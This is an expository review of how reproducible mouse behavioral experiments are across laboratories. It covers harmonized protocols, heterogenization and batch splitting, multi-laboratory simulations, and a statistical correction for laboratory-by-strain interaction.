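The newest study, *Laboratory conditions matter* (2026), is also the hardest to reconcile with the hope that matching laboratories is enough to get the same results. Mallien, Munk and colleagues sent five-week-old littermates from one breeder to four German laboratories. Each laboratory kept some mice alone and others in groups of four. The laboratories used the same apparatus, testing times, handling and written procedures, but deliberately left other conditions as they were.

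Averaged over all sites and both sexes, housing had no effect on the distance traveled in the open field (single and grouped mice differed by 0.01 standard deviations). At one site, though, single-housed males moved clearly less than grouped males (by 0.92 standard deviations), while at another they moved more (by 0.70, which was not significant). Among males, 67% of the site-to-site variation in the housing effect was beyond what chance would produce, compared with 0% among females.

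The pattern reversed on an elevated ring-shaped maze, a relative of the plus maze. The effect of housing on open-arm time was consistent across sites in males, but in females 78% of the variation between sites was beyond what chance would explain. It is hard to think of a biological reason for this reversal. The researchers also tested many measures in both sexes, so the result for male activity (P = 0.03) could easily be a false positive, though the result for females on the maze (P = 0.004) is harder to dismiss.

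One reason for such disagreements may be that the experience of group housing differed between sites. At one site, 55% of the grouped males had wounds, and the researchers had to break up a cage after a severe fight. No other site recorded any wounds. A shared protocol can specify four males in the same kind of cage, but it cannot control how they behave toward each other. The treatment itself therefore varied between laboratories, which would appear in the statistics as an interaction.

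The same study included a small trial of central scoring. People at each site rated how elaborate the mice's nests were, and then one expert rated all the nests from photographs. For females at one site, the estimated effect of housing changed from a negligible 0.29 standard deviations to a large 1.28. But the share of variation in effects across sites and sexes that exceeded chance was 73% with local scoring and 75% with central scoring, so inconsistent scoring was a problem but not the reason the results differed.

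### Which features go with agreement?

The strongest evidence is that laboratories agree more often when an effect is large. In the study by Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, six of the seven laboratories tested a lower and a higher dose of clozapine, which makes mice less active. All six found a significant effect at the higher dose. Four found one at the lower dose, and the other two saw a trend in the same direction. The higher dose gave more consistent results even though fewer mice received it (12 per laboratory, against 16 for the lower dose). Because the researchers chose the doses and assigned the mice to them, this is a real test of whether larger effects are found more consistently. But a larger effect is easier to detect in any single laboratory, so the test does not show that mice's responses to the higher dose vary less between laboratories.

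A direct test using one drug, one strain and one simple measure also supported harmonization. The 1999 and 2026 studies found different results across laboratories that shared a protocol, but neither included laboratories working without one, so they do not contradict this finding.

The evidence that automation helps laboratories agree is indirect, because it comes from comparing different tests. Automated tasks and cages have tended to give consistent results across laboratories, while the plus maze, which people often score by hand, has not, but these tests differ in many ways besides automation. Automated recording alone is evidently not enough, since the seven laboratories that tested MK-801 all recorded movement automatically and still disagreed considerably about the size of the effect under their local protocols. Automated training might do more, but the International Brain Laboratory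 did not train a comparison group by hand.

Long observation should help because a score based on several days contains less chance variation than one based on five minutes. Like testing more mice, this would make comparisons between laboratories clearer without removing a true interaction. Long observation could also reduce the interaction itself, if much of the disagreement comes from how strains react to a new place and that reaction fades. This would be easy to test with existing home-cage recordings, by comparing laboratories on the first ten minutes and then on the whole recording.

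The least settled claim is that laboratories agree more when mice are handled little. Tests of alcohol drinking and the IntelliCage involve hardly any handling, and both have given consistent strain differences. But the mice in the decision task had surgery, daily handling during recovery and then weeks of sessions with their heads fixed in place, and they ended up behaving alike in seven laboratories. Perhaps handling matters less once mice are used to it, so familiarity may be the important feature. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a demanding task leaves a mouse less opportunity to do anything else.

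In their sawfly experiment, Mundinger and colleagues compared two behaviors that required different amounts of handling. Someone had to grip a larva with forceps and drop it to make it play dead, whereas a camera recorded its movements with little interference. The researchers predicted that laboratories would differ more on playing dead. Even a clear difference would not show that handling was the cause, because a person judged when the larva stopped playing dead, while software measured how far it moved. In a cleaner test, several laboratories would score one behavior in the same way, with half the animals handled beforehand and half left alone.

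## Does varying conditions within one laboratory make results more replicable?

Heterogenization has made results more consistent when one laboratory repeats an experiment, although some of the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Trials across several laboratories in 2011, 2022 and 2024 found little or no benefit, most likely because the researchers varied conditions that contribute little to the disagreement between laboratories.

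### How to build a heterogenized experiment

The researcher first chooses which conditions to vary. A good choice is a condition that normally differs between laboratories, affects how much strains differ, is easy to set and is not the subject of the study. For their 2011 trial, Richter and colleagues chose the age of the mice and cage enrichment (the objects in the cage), because earlier studies had found that both affect many behaviors.

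The researcher then crosses the conditions. In this trial, mice were 8 or 16 weeks old at testing and lived with either a plastic shelter or climbing structures, giving four combinations. Each laboratory had 16 C57BL/6 and 16 DBA/2 mice, housed four to a cage, so each combination had one cage of each strain. These two cages stood one above the other in the rack and formed a block. For comparison, each laboratory also ran a standardized experiment with the same number of mice, all 12 weeks old and given paper tissues for nesting.

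Every block has to contain every strain, or a difference between the strains could be an effect of age or housing. The analysis must also include the block:

score = overall average + strain + block + individual error

An invented example shows what the block term does. Each figure is the average distance in meters for four mice of the same strain and block. Within each group, the standard deviation is 4 meters.

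| Block | Strain A | Strain B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks, shelter | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| 8 weeks, climbing structures | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 16 weeks, shelter | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 16 weeks, climbing structures | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Average | 40 | 27 | 13 |

If the researcher leaves the blocks out of the model, the effects of age and housing count as random scatter, and the 95% confidence interval for the strain difference runs from about 8 to 18 meters. Including them narrows the interval to about 10 to 16 meters, almost exactly as narrow as if all 32 mice had lived in the same conditions. This is why Würbel could say, in Katsnelson's 2009 article *Are lab standards harmful?*, that heterogenization takes no extra animals.

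The narrow interval describes the average difference over these four conditions and is less informative about a fifth. To predict the difference elsewhere, a researcher can use the variation in the strain difference from block to block as the error, as Fisher did with farms. The four differences then give an interval from about 6 to 20 meters. This is still only a rough guide, because the four conditions were chosen by the researcher, not drawn at random. Richter and colleagues analyzed each laboratory's results with strain and block in the model, the method that gives the narrow interval.

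### A re-analysis and four model laboratories

The first evidence for heterogenization came from a 2009 reanalysis by Richter, Garner and Würbel of the Swiss study of cage enrichment, in which three laboratories had tested 432 mice of three strains in two types of cage at three times. They treated each combination of laboratory, cage and time as a separate experiment, giving 18 experiments with an average of 8 mice per strain. According to Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009), these small standardized experiments produced nearly ten times as many false positives as chance would. When the researchers re-sorted the mice into groups that each contained one mouse of every strain from every environment, the false positives fell to the number expected by chance.

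The re-sorting is a good demonstration of how local conditions can produce misleading strain differences, but it was almost guaranteed to succeed. Every new group contained the same mix of environments, so the environments could no longer make one group differ from another. A single laboratory also can't use this method, because it requires mice tested in three laboratories. Crabbe told Laursen (2009), in *Experimental design could reduce need for animal tests*, that Würbel's team "would need to show it experimentally". He also doubted that the problem was so urgent, because other researchers repeat any provocative experiment and robust findings survive. Würbel agreed that not every study could involve several laboratories, and said the next task was to find one or two factors to vary within one.

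The team published that experiment a year later in *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments* (Richter, Garner and Auer, 2010). Their four "model laboratories" were versions of one experiment that differed in background noise, lighting, cage size and the age of the mice. In each version they compared two strains twice, once with all mice treated alike and once with the mice divided among four combinations of two varied conditions.

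*Intentional variation increases result validity in mouse testing*, innovations-report's repost of a Purdue press release, says that the heterogenized experiments varied less than the standardized ones on 33 of 36 behavioral measures. The standardized experiments showed up to five times as much variation. Garner said that varying any two conditions was enough to "virtually eliminate disagreement between laboratories". He explained that, in theory, the choice of conditions should not matter because any variation creates spread among the mice.

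Results from the model laboratories were much easier to reconcile than results from real ones. The model laboratories differed in a few conditions that the researchers had chosen, of the same kind that one can vary within an experiment. Real laboratories also differ in their staff, buildings and microbes. Garner recognized this and said the next step was to repeat the work in laboratories across Europe.

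### The dispute over 36 measures

Before those 33 out of 36 can count as evidence, one has to know how the researchers measured agreement. They used the F-ratio of the interaction between strain and experiment:

F = (variance from the interaction + remaining scatter) ÷ remaining scatter

If the strain difference is the same in every experiment, the interaction contributes nothing and F is about 1. The more the strain difference varies between experiments, the larger F becomes. F is a ratio without units, so a researcher can compare its value for meters traveled with its value for seconds spent in a corner. The team calculated 36 F-ratios for the standardized experiments and 36 for the heterogenized ones, then tested whether one set was lower.

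A drawback of F here is that it can fall for two reasons. The strain differences may agree better across experiments, or the mice within each experiment may vary more, which increases the residual variation. In the second case, the results look more consistent even though the experiments differ as much as before.

In *Does systematic variation improve the reproducibility of animal experiments?*, Jonker, Günther and colleagues (2013) objected that the statistical test treated the 36 measures as independent, although they came from three behavioral tests of the same mice. A mouse exploring the edge of an arena cannot be exploring the center at the same time, and a bold mouse is likely to be bold in more than one test. Treating such related measures as independent, which is called pseudoreplication, makes chance results look significant far too often. When Jonker and colleagues grouped the related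 measures and compared only those that seemed independent, they found no detectable difference between the designs.

If heterogenization had no effect, each of the 36 measures would have an even chance of favoring it. If the measures were also independent, 33 or more would favor it about once in nine million trials. If they contained only as much information as five independent measures (a figure chosen for illustration), even a unanimous result would occur by chance once in 32 trials. The true strength of the evidence lies between these extremes and is probably much closer to the second.

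The statistician Russell Wolfinger published a separate re-analysis in the same issue of Nature Methods, and Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) replied to it.

Jonker and colleagues' result does not prove that heterogenization fails, since a test on a handful of measures can easily miss a real improvement. But they pointed out that each design had only four experiments, so a single odd standardized experiment, perhaps run during a noisy week, could have raised the F-ratios of many measures at once. Making up for that would have required more experiments rather than more measures on the same mice. They also warned that researchers who assume a heterogenized experiment replicates well may run fewer replications and so miss the cases in which it does not.

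### Six real laboratories

Richter and colleagues ran the European experiment in six laboratories, in Giessen, Münster, Munich, Mannheim, Zurich and Utrecht. Each laboratory ordered its own 64 female mice and ran both designs about a week or two apart, with half of the laboratories starting with each design. The laboratories used the same supplier, test order and basic protocols, but otherwise followed their own practices. Three tested mice in the animals' active phase and three in the resting phase. Recorded lighting ranged from 20 to 220 lux, and the arenas and tracking software also differed.

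The mice went through five tests in four days. They had to climb over a barrier, hold on to a pole, explore a raised, ring-shaped maze and an open field, and, a day after the open field, explore the same field with a pine cone in the middle. These tests produced 29 measures.

The strain-by-laboratory interaction was smaller under heterogenization, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.049). When the researchers added the blocks to the model, the P value rose to 0.076. They concluded that part of the effect had come from the position of the cages in the rack and not from age or enrichment. The P value could also have risen because the block term removes the scatter that age and enrichment produce. If that scatter had been lowering the F-ratios, accounting for it would weaken the apparent benefit.

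The published F-ratios show where the improvement came from. Six of the 29 measures describe how mice explored the pine cone: time spent near it, number of visits and distance traveled, each for a smaller and a larger circle around it.

| Measures | Average F, standardized | Average F, heterogenized |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 6.33 | 4.77 |
| Six measures of exploring the object | 12.39 | 4.91 |
| The other 23 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

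Nearly all of the improvement came from one behavior in one test. On the other 23 measures, the designs gave equally inconsistent results. Setting aside the six measures with the best results biases the comparison somewhat against heterogenization, but they overlap so much that they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Jonker and colleagues raised the same problem two years later about the earlier experiment. The improvement in exploring the object may be real, but counting it six times in the P value exaggerates the support for heterogenization in general.

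Even taken at face value, the improvement was modest. Under the random-laboratory model, the average F-ratios correspond to a σ_SL of about 0.58 with standardization and 0.49 with heterogenization, a drop that would raise coverage from roughly 56% to 63%.

Large disagreements remained under both designs. DBA/2 mice stretched forward cautiously on the maze more often than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but less often in Munich. They explored the pine cone much longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but for less time in Zurich. For most measures, however, the laboratory changed the size of the strain difference, not its direction.

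Richter and colleagues suggested that age and enrichment might have been poor choices of factors to vary, that the settings chosen for them might have been too similar, or that three weeks of housing before the tests might have been too little. Heterogenization added some variation within laboratories, but not reliably. The variance was larger than under standardization on 23 of 29 measures for DBA/2 mice and on 18 of 29 for C57BL/6 mice.

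The design of the trial may have mattered more than any of this. In the standardized experiments, all six laboratories used 12-week-old mice and the same nesting material. Laboratories working independently would have chosen different ages and cages, and some of their disagreement would have come from those choices. Because the trial had already removed those differences between the standardized laboratories, varying age and enrichment could correct almost none of their disagreement. It could help only by increasing the spread among the mice, or if the effects of age or enrichment on the strains differed between laboratories. The trial was therefore a fair test of Garner's theory that any spread among the mice makes results more replicable, and the result counts against that theory, but it was a poor test of the more plausible idea that a researcher should vary the conditions that make laboratories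 disagree.

### Testing time and small batches

Richter and colleagues thought that varying conditions during the test, such as time of day, noise or light, might work better because these affect behavior more directly. Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019) varied the time of day in *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*. They kept 24 C57BL/6J and 24 DBA/2N females in cages of three and tested one mouse from each cage in the early morning, one in the late morning and one in the late afternoon. The lights went off at 9 a.m., so only the early-morning tests took place in the light phase.

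The strain differences depended on the time of day. DBA/2N mice appeared more anxious and explored less than C57BL/6J mice in one or both of the morning groups, but these differences disappeared in the afternoon. The interaction between strain and time of day was significant for time spent on the open arms of the plus maze (P = 0.010) and for several other measures. In a labyrinth test of learning, the strains differed significantly only in the early group. A test in which mice could choose whether to leave their home cage gave the same result at every time tested.

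Testing time thus meets one requirement for a good factor, since it changes the difference between strains. It is unclear why it does so, because neither the light phase nor the mice's usual activity at that hour predicted when a strain difference would appear. A laboratory therefore could not avoid the problem by testing all its mice in the dark.

Bodden and colleagues then used the same mice to simulate heterogenization. They formed three standardized experiments, each with mice from one testing time, and three heterogenized experiments, each with mice from two testing times. The F-ratios across 20 measures were significantly lower for the heterogenized experiments (P = 0.001).

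That result follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose the strain difference is 20 meters in the early morning, 20 in the late morning and 2 in the afternoon. Three standardized experiments, one at each time, would give 20, 20 and 2. If three heterogenized experiments each mix a different pair of times, they would give 20, 11 and 11, so the gap between the highest and lowest result falls from 18 to 9. Mixing pairs of times halves the gap whatever the numbers, because the hour was the only planned difference between the experiments. The simulation shows how heterogenization works when the researcher varies the right condition, but Bodden and colleagues left open whether testing time is the right condition for laboratories that differ in many other ways.

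A simpler method does not require the researcher to know which conditions matter. The neuroscientist Richard Paylor suggested in 2009 that researchers split an experiment into batches and test them on different days. Whatever changes in between, such as the staff, the temperature or the noise, then varies within the experiment. In *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020) tried this with males of three inbred strains and one hybrid. In the conventional design, they tested nine mice of each strain at one time. In the split design, they tested three of each strain at each of three times, some weeks apart. They ran each design four times over a year and a half.

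Unlike the 2009 and 2019 studies, this one actually ran each design, using separate mice. Splitting the experiment made results across 16 measures significantly more consistent in three of the six pairwise comparisons among the four strains. In two of those three, the confidence intervals also contained the overall strain difference more often, and significance tests gave the correct result more often. The other three comparisons were already fairly consistent under the conventional design, so there was less to improve.

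The other comparisons may not have had much room for improvement either. Of the 96 interactions the researchers tested in the conventional design, four were significant at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None was significant in the split design. But with only four repetitions, such tests detect only large interactions, and some of the disagreements were striking. In two comparisons, for example, one conventional experiment found the opposite strain difference in stress hormones from another, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The six comparisons also share strains, so the three successes are not independent confirmations.

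This is still the best evidence that heterogenization works within one laboratory. The method is also practical, since many laboratories already receive their animals in batches. A researcher who splits an experiment into batches has to include every strain in each one, as von Kortzfleisch and colleagues did. The main disadvantage is that batches differ in many ways at once, so if the strain difference changes from one batch to the next, the researcher will not know why.

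### Several experimenters and several breeding sites

In March 2019, experts in animal biology, experimental design and statistics met in Blonay, Switzerland, and recommended heterogenization as an alternative to strict standardization. Voelkl, Altman and colleagues (2020) set out their case in *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation*. At the time, only one trial, in 2011, had compared the two designs for mouse behavior across real laboratories, and its results were disappointing. Two more trials have made the comparison since then.

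*Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (2022) reports a trial in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. Experimenters seemed an excellent factor to vary after the findings from Mogil's laboratory. They also always differ between laboratories, and hardly any study is about them. Four people in each laboratory each ran a complete experiment with about 12 C57BL/6J and 12 DBA/2N females. The researchers randomly chose one person's experiment to represent the standardized design and combined a third of the mice from each of the other three for the heterogenized design. Because everyone did the same work, no experimenter knew which design they were in.

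To avoid the problem from 2010, the researchers kept only ten measures, none strongly correlated with another. The strain differences were not significantly more consistent across laboratories with three experimenters than with one (P = 0.31), and the confidence intervals did not contain the overall difference significantly more often (P = 0.39). When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten other ways of assigning experimenters to the designs, using three experimenters gave significantly more consistent results in one of them, which is unsurprising with that many attempts.

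On half of the measures, the size of the difference between strains clearly varied across laboratories. For example, in a new cage, DBA/2N mice reared up more often than C57BL/6J mice in Bern and less often in Osnabrück, while Münster found no difference.

The researchers then estimated that laboratories accounted for a median of 25% of the variation across the ten measures, experimenters for 5%, and unexplained differences between individual mice for 47%. The estimates ranged from 0 to 64% for laboratories and from 0 to 27% for experimenters, but the laboratory accounted for more of the variation than the experimenter on nine of the ten measures.

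These figures explain why the method failed. With one experimenter per laboratory, both the laboratory and the person separate one laboratory's result from another's, which makes 25 + 5 = 30. With three experimenters, the personal part averages out to a third, leaving 25 + 5/3, or about 26.7. Even if everything works perfectly, the variation between laboratories falls by only about a ninth. (The calculation is rough, because it uses medians and because the percentages combine laboratory effects with strain-by-laboratory interactions.)

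The four experimenters in each laboratory worked one after another, each with a new delivery of mice, so the 5% attributed to them also includes anything else that changed between deliveries. If people and batches together account for so little, splitting an experiment into batches is unlikely to reproduce the differences between laboratories, however well it works within a single laboratory.

Suman and Lino de Oliveira (2022), in *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies*, found the experimenter's small role counterintuitive. It contrasts with the 34% in Mogil's tail test, which depends much more on the experimenter. The 2022 team accepted that using several experimenters might still help in studies with a lot of handling.

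Suman and Lino de Oliveira were more interested in the unexplained 47%, and proposed varying the phase of the females' estrous cycle, the sex of the mice or their way of coping with stress. However, a large source of individual variation is not necessarily a good factor to vary. The estrous cycle might well explain some of the variation among individuals, and accounting for it would make each experiment more precise. But if every laboratory's females are at random phases, each laboratory already has a similar mix, so the cycle cannot explain why the laboratories disagree.

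The 2024 trial gave heterogenization a better chance in one respect. In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues sent male C57BL/6J mice from six breeding sites to six Swiss laboratories. Each laboratory received a standardized group of 24 mice from a different site, as might happen if researchers ordered independently, and a mixed group of 30, with six mice from each of the other five sites. The mixed groups in any two laboratories therefore shared four of their five sources. If breeding site had been an important cause of disagreement between laboratories, the mixed groups should have agreed much better than the standardized ones.

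Results from the mixed groups were no more replicable across laboratories than those from the standardized groups. Differences between laboratories explained an average of 15.3% of the variance in both. About 76% of the results from mixed groups fell within the confidence interval for the average of all six laboratories, compared with 74% of those from standardized groups. Mixing also did not make the groups more varied, since the mixed group had the larger variance in 45 of 84 comparisons and the smaller in 39.

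Mice from different breeding sites did differ. A statistical classifier using 14 measures of body weight, blood and behavior on the plus maze identified a mouse's breeding site 41% of the time, against 17% by chance. But it identified the test laboratory 66% of the time, although the same woman had tested all the mice with the same equipment. Across all the measures, the laboratory explained 11.2% of the variance and the breeding site 4.0%. Their interaction explained another 11.4%, meaning that the effect of a mouse's breeding site depended on where it was tested.

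Jaric and colleagues had expected a larger effect, because their 2022 study found lasting differences between mice reared in different facilities. They suggest that professional breeders keep mice in more similar conditions than research institutes do, and the six sites belonged to only three companies. Housing the males in pairs may also have made mice from the same site more varied, since dominant males can have up to five times as much testosterone as subordinate ones.

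This trial could not test whether heterogenization makes comparisons more replicable, because it had only one strain and no treatment. It could measure laboratory effects but not strain-by-laboratory interactions. Breeding site could still change a strain difference or the effect of a drug. But the result makes varying breeding site less likely to be worthwhile, since a factor that barely affects the mice is unlikely to change how they respond to something else.

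### How much variation must the factor produce?

The papers on all three multi-laboratory trials give much the same explanation. For results to hold across laboratories, varying a condition has to produce about as much variation within a laboratory as exists between laboratories. Varying age, enrichment, experimenters or breeding sites produced too little.

To check this, Richter and colleagues divided the strain-by-laboratory interaction by the strain-by-block interaction, each measured as a mean square (a variance that takes account of the number of groups). The ratio is about 1 if the strain difference varies as much between blocks in one laboratory as between blocks in different laboratories. Heterogenization lowered the ratio significantly (P = 0.039), but the ratio was far above 1 under both designs.

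A ratio near 1 would not be enough. Suppose every laboratory gave half its mice a sedative. If the sedative slowed the active strain more than the inactive one, the strain difference would vary much more between blocks, and the ratio would fall. But the laboratories would disagree as much as before about the average strain difference, because the sedative is not why they disagree. The extra variation would be useful only as a warning that the strain difference depends on conditions.

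The varied condition therefore has to be a major cause of disagreement between laboratories. A simpler way to test this is to harmonize the condition by giving every laboratory the same setting, which should remove whatever part of the disagreement the condition causes. Varying the condition within each laboratory can remove about the same part at best. So if laboratories agree no better after harmonizing a condition, there is little reason to expect varying it to help.

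Testing time is the obvious condition to vary, because Bodden and colleagues found that it changes strain differences, and laboratories test at different times. A trial could compare three arrangements in the same laboratories: each laboratory tests at its usual hour, all test at the same hour of the light cycle, or each tests half of every strain at one hour and half at another. The researchers should compare the variance of the strain difference between laboratories directly, rather than through F-ratios, so that additional scatter among the mice is not mistaken for agreement. If harmonizing and varying the hour both improved agreement, varying it would be the better choice, since the result would not depend on a single hour.

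A reliable test of whether heterogenization halves the variance between laboratories would take roughly 50 laboratories, many more than any trial so far has used. With six laboratories per design and one measure, the variance would have to be about five times as large in one design as in the other for the difference to reach significance, even with unlimited mice. With three laboratories per design, it would have to be 19 times as large. Using the same laboratories for both designs and adding independent measures would reduce the number of laboratories needed, but the trials of 2011, 2022 and 2024 could still easily have missed a modest benefit.

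A smaller, less expensive study could first estimate how much a condition contributes to variation in results. The three laboratories in the 2022 study were too few to compare the designs precisely, but their 12 experimenters were enough for at least a rough estimate of how much experimenters matter. A few laboratories could similarly estimate the effect of testing time by each testing both strains at several times of day. If the time of day changed the strain difference much less than the laboratory did, the larger trial would be unnecessary.

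## Do multi-laboratory studies or a statistical correction work better?

Varying conditions within one laboratory has so far done little to make results agree across laboratories. Researchers can instead divide an experiment among several laboratories, or run it in one and widen the confidence interval to reflect how much laboratories usually disagree. Dividing the experiment works better where it is feasible, because it brings the estimate closer to the average across laboratories. Widening the interval doesn't change the estimate, but a single team can do it without partners or extra mice.

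### The 2018 simulation

In 2018, Voelkl and colleagues compared the designs in computer simulations, treating each published study as a laboratory. Their main data came from 50 studies of hypothermia (cooling the animal) as a treatment for stroke in rodents. Each study reported the mean and standard deviation of infarct volume (the amount of brain tissue the stroke killed) in treated and untreated animals. The researchers divided each study's figures by its untreated mean to put them on one scale. A meta-analysis of the studies gave an average reduction in infarct volume of 47.8%, which they took as the true effect.

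To simulate a study in one laboratory, they

1. picked one of the 50 studies at random;
2. drew 12 values for untreated animals and 12 for treated ones from normal distributions with that study's averages and standard deviations;
3. calculated the effect, its 95% confidence interval and its significance;
4. checked whether the interval contained 47.8%; and
5. repeated all this 100,000 times.

For a multi-laboratory study, they picked two, three or four studies in the first step and drew an equal share of the 24 values from each.

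| Laboratories | Coverage probability | Share of studies that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The number of animals was the same in every row, and adding a second laboratory produced the largest gain. Coverage also rose with the number of laboratories for all 12 other treatments the researchers tried, which were for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer.

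As the random-laboratory model predicts, testing more animals in one laboratory lowered coverage, because the interval narrowed around that laboratory's own effect. By the model's formula, a coverage of 48% with 12 animals per group corresponds to about 61% with 6 and 36% with 24. (This is approximate, because the real studies differed in how much their animals varied.)

Splitting did not help very small studies. With only 12 animals in total, the share of studies that missed the effect rose from 0.30 with one laboratory to 0.36 with three. A study in one laboratory can miss a real effect because its few animals vary too much or because the treatment does little in that laboratory. Using several laboratories reduces the second risk, but it also adds the differences between laboratories to the scatter, which widens the interval. The benefit outweighed the wider interval with 24 or 48 animals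 but not with 12, which gave each of three laboratories only two treated and two untreated animals. Voelkl and colleagues therefore suggest splitting an experiment only if it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in one laboratory (80% power).

### What the simulation leaves open

Even with four laboratories, coverage was 0.87 rather than 0.95. The researchers' analysis included terms for treatment and laboratory but not for their interaction. It therefore treated disagreement among four laboratories as scatter among 24 animals, which made the intervals too narrow. An analysis that treats the laboratories as a random sample would start from four estimates of the treatment effect, one per laboratory, and its interval would extend 3.2 standard errors to either side instead of about 2. With two laboratories it would extend 12.7, which is usually too wide to be useful.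 Two laboratories can improve an estimate a good deal but give little information about how much laboratories disagree.

Voelkl and colleagues checked for false positives and found a rate near 5% in every design. They drew treated and untreated animals from the same distribution, so the treatment had no effect in any laboratory. Würbel had warned about a different case, in which a treatment has real local effects that average out to zero. In the random-laboratory model, the chance of a significant result is then one minus the coverage probability. If the effect varied between laboratories as much as hypothermia's did, that chance would be 52% with one laboratory and 13% with four. This drop is a better argument for multi-laboratory studies than the paper's own check.

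The "true" effect was an average of published results, and researchers publish disappointing results less often, so the real reduction may well be smaller than 47.8%. Voelkl and colleagues accept this, but point out that nothing suggests that removing the bias would make the studies disagree less. That seems right, and the comparison between designs depends mostly on how much the studies disagree.

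A more serious limitation is that the data concerned diseases, not behavior, and that each "laboratory" was an independent study with its own methods, strain and sometimes species. Across the 13 treatments, a median of 85% of the variation in results was more than chance would produce. In *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, Usui, Macleod and colleagues (2021) examined the sources of such variation in almost 800 studies of stroke in rats. After they allowed for the type of treatment, 46% of the variation in its effect lay between studies and only 2% between strains. Among untreated rats, the standard deviation of infarct volume was 18% of the average with one method of blocking the artery and 53% with another. Some of the disagreement in the simulation may therefore come from different surgical methods, which partners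 in a joint study would normally agree on beforehand.

In *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary on the simulation, Karp (2018) warned that laboratories with a harmonized protocol might gain less from working together. The drug trial by Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues supports this warning for one mouse behavior, the distance traveled in an open field. When laboratories use their own protocols, dividing 12 mice per group among four laboratories instead of testing them all in one reduces the estimated typical error from a factor of 1.35 to 1.19. Under the harmonized protocol, it falls only from 1.16 to 1.12.

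### A correction for the interaction

In 2005, the statistician Yoav Benjamini, Neri Kafkafi and their colleagues argued for a statistical remedy, in which researchers judge a strain difference against the strain-by-laboratory interaction as well as the scatter among mice. *Hunting out the real uncertainty* (Benjamini, 2024) shows the effect on an experiment with eight inbred strains in three laboratories. In the usual analysis, the strains differed significantly on 15 of 17 measures of movement. When the analysis treated the laboratories as a random sample, the strains still differed significantly on 11.

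That analysis requires data from several laboratories. In 2017 the group adapted it for a team with only one, which borrows the size of the interaction from earlier experiments elsewhere. It does so through a ratio called γ (gamma):

γ = standard deviation of the interaction ÷ standard deviation within groups = σ_SL ÷ σ

A ratio has no units. If other laboratories recorded distance in centimeters, a team that works in inches cannot use their interaction of, say, 300 centimeters, but it can use a γ of 0.5. The team multiplies γ by its own within-group standard deviation, s, to estimate the interaction on its own scale. In the random-laboratory model, the variance of a strain difference is 2σ²/n + 2σ_SL². Replacing σ with s and σ_SL with γs gives

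corrected standard error = s√(2/n + 2γ²)

The methods section of Jaljuli and colleagues has the same formula for groups of unequal size, with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ in place of 2/n.

In their data on the body weight of female mice, for example, the standard deviation within a strain was about 1.4 grams and that of the interaction about 0.8 grams, so γ was 0.57. With 10 mice per strain, the usual standard error is 1.4 × √0.2, or 0.63 grams. The corrected one is 1.4 × √(0.2 + 0.65), or 1.29 grams. The difference between two strains must then be about 2.7 grams, instead of 1.3, to be significant. Adding mice helps only a little, since the corrected standard error cannot fall below 1.4 × 0.57 × √2, or 1.13 grams.

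The formula assumes that γ is the same in the new laboratory as in the earlier ones. This is reasonable if the laboratories differ only in their units or the scale of their equipment. It is a poor assumption for a laboratory that has reduced its scatter by strict standardization, because the formula then reduces the estimated interaction by the same proportion. In the earlier example, with σ_SL at 0.5, σ at 1 and 16 mice per strain, γ is 0.5 and the correction raises coverage from 62% to 95%. If the laboratory halves its scatter and the interaction stays the same, coverage is only about 71% with the correction and 37% without it. The correction still helps much in that case, but it works least well for strictly standardized laboratories, which are the ones Würbel was worried about.

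### The test on 152 published comparisons

Jaljuli and colleagues tested the correction on 152 strain comparisons from five published studies in the Mouse Phenome Database, a public archive at The Jackson Laboratory. The comparisons covered body weight, grip strength, distance traveled in an open field, time spent in its center, and how long a mouse hangs motionless when suspended by its tail.

The researchers repeated the comparisons in three laboratories, one at The Jackson Laboratory in Maine and two at Tel Aviv University, usually with about 10 mice per group. They deliberately left much of the procedure uncoordinated. They called a difference replicable if it was significant in the combined data when the laboratories were treated as a random sample. By this standard, 53 differences were replicable and 99 were not. They then checked which differences would have been significant under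 each test in the original studies.

| Test applied to the original study | Significant among the 99 non-replicable | Significant among the 53 replicable |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test, P below 0.05 | 59 (59.6%) | 46 (87%) |
| Usual test, P below 0.005 | 24 (24%) | 38 (72%) |
| Corrected with γ, P below 0.05 | 12 (12.1%) | 35 (66%) |

The correction removed 47 differences that the three laboratories did not confirm, but also 11 that they did. This looks like a very good result, but there are several reasons to expect the correction to work less well elsewhere.

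The same three laboratories supplied γ and decided which differences were replicable. If they happened to disagree strongly about distance traveled, γ for distance would be large, and the correction would remove many differences in distance. The three laboratories would also fail to confirm those differences. Some of the correction's success therefore comes from using the same laboratories for both purposes.

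Jaljuli and colleagues repeated the test with independent values of γ from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a network of centers that use coordinated protocols. These values were available for 92 of the comparisons. Among the 59 non-replicable ones, the correction reduced the share that was significant from 51% to 24%, while power fell only from 91% to 88%. With γ from the three laboratories, the correction reduced the share to 10% and power to 61% for the same 92 comparisons. The consortium's γ tended to be smaller, as one would expect given the coordinated protocols. The independent test is the better guide for users, and it suggests that the correction would remove about half of the non-replicable findings and very few of the replicable ones.

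Part of the correction's benefit comes from making the test stricter. Lowering the threshold to 0.005, which some statisticians recommend for all of science, removed 35 of the 59 non-replicable findings without using any information about laboratories. The correction removed 12 more than the lower threshold did, but also lost 3 more replicable findings. It would be fairer to compare the correction with a uniform threshold low enough to give the same 66% power, but the paper does not report that comparison. In principle the correction should do better, because it makes the test stricter only for measures on which laboratories disagree.

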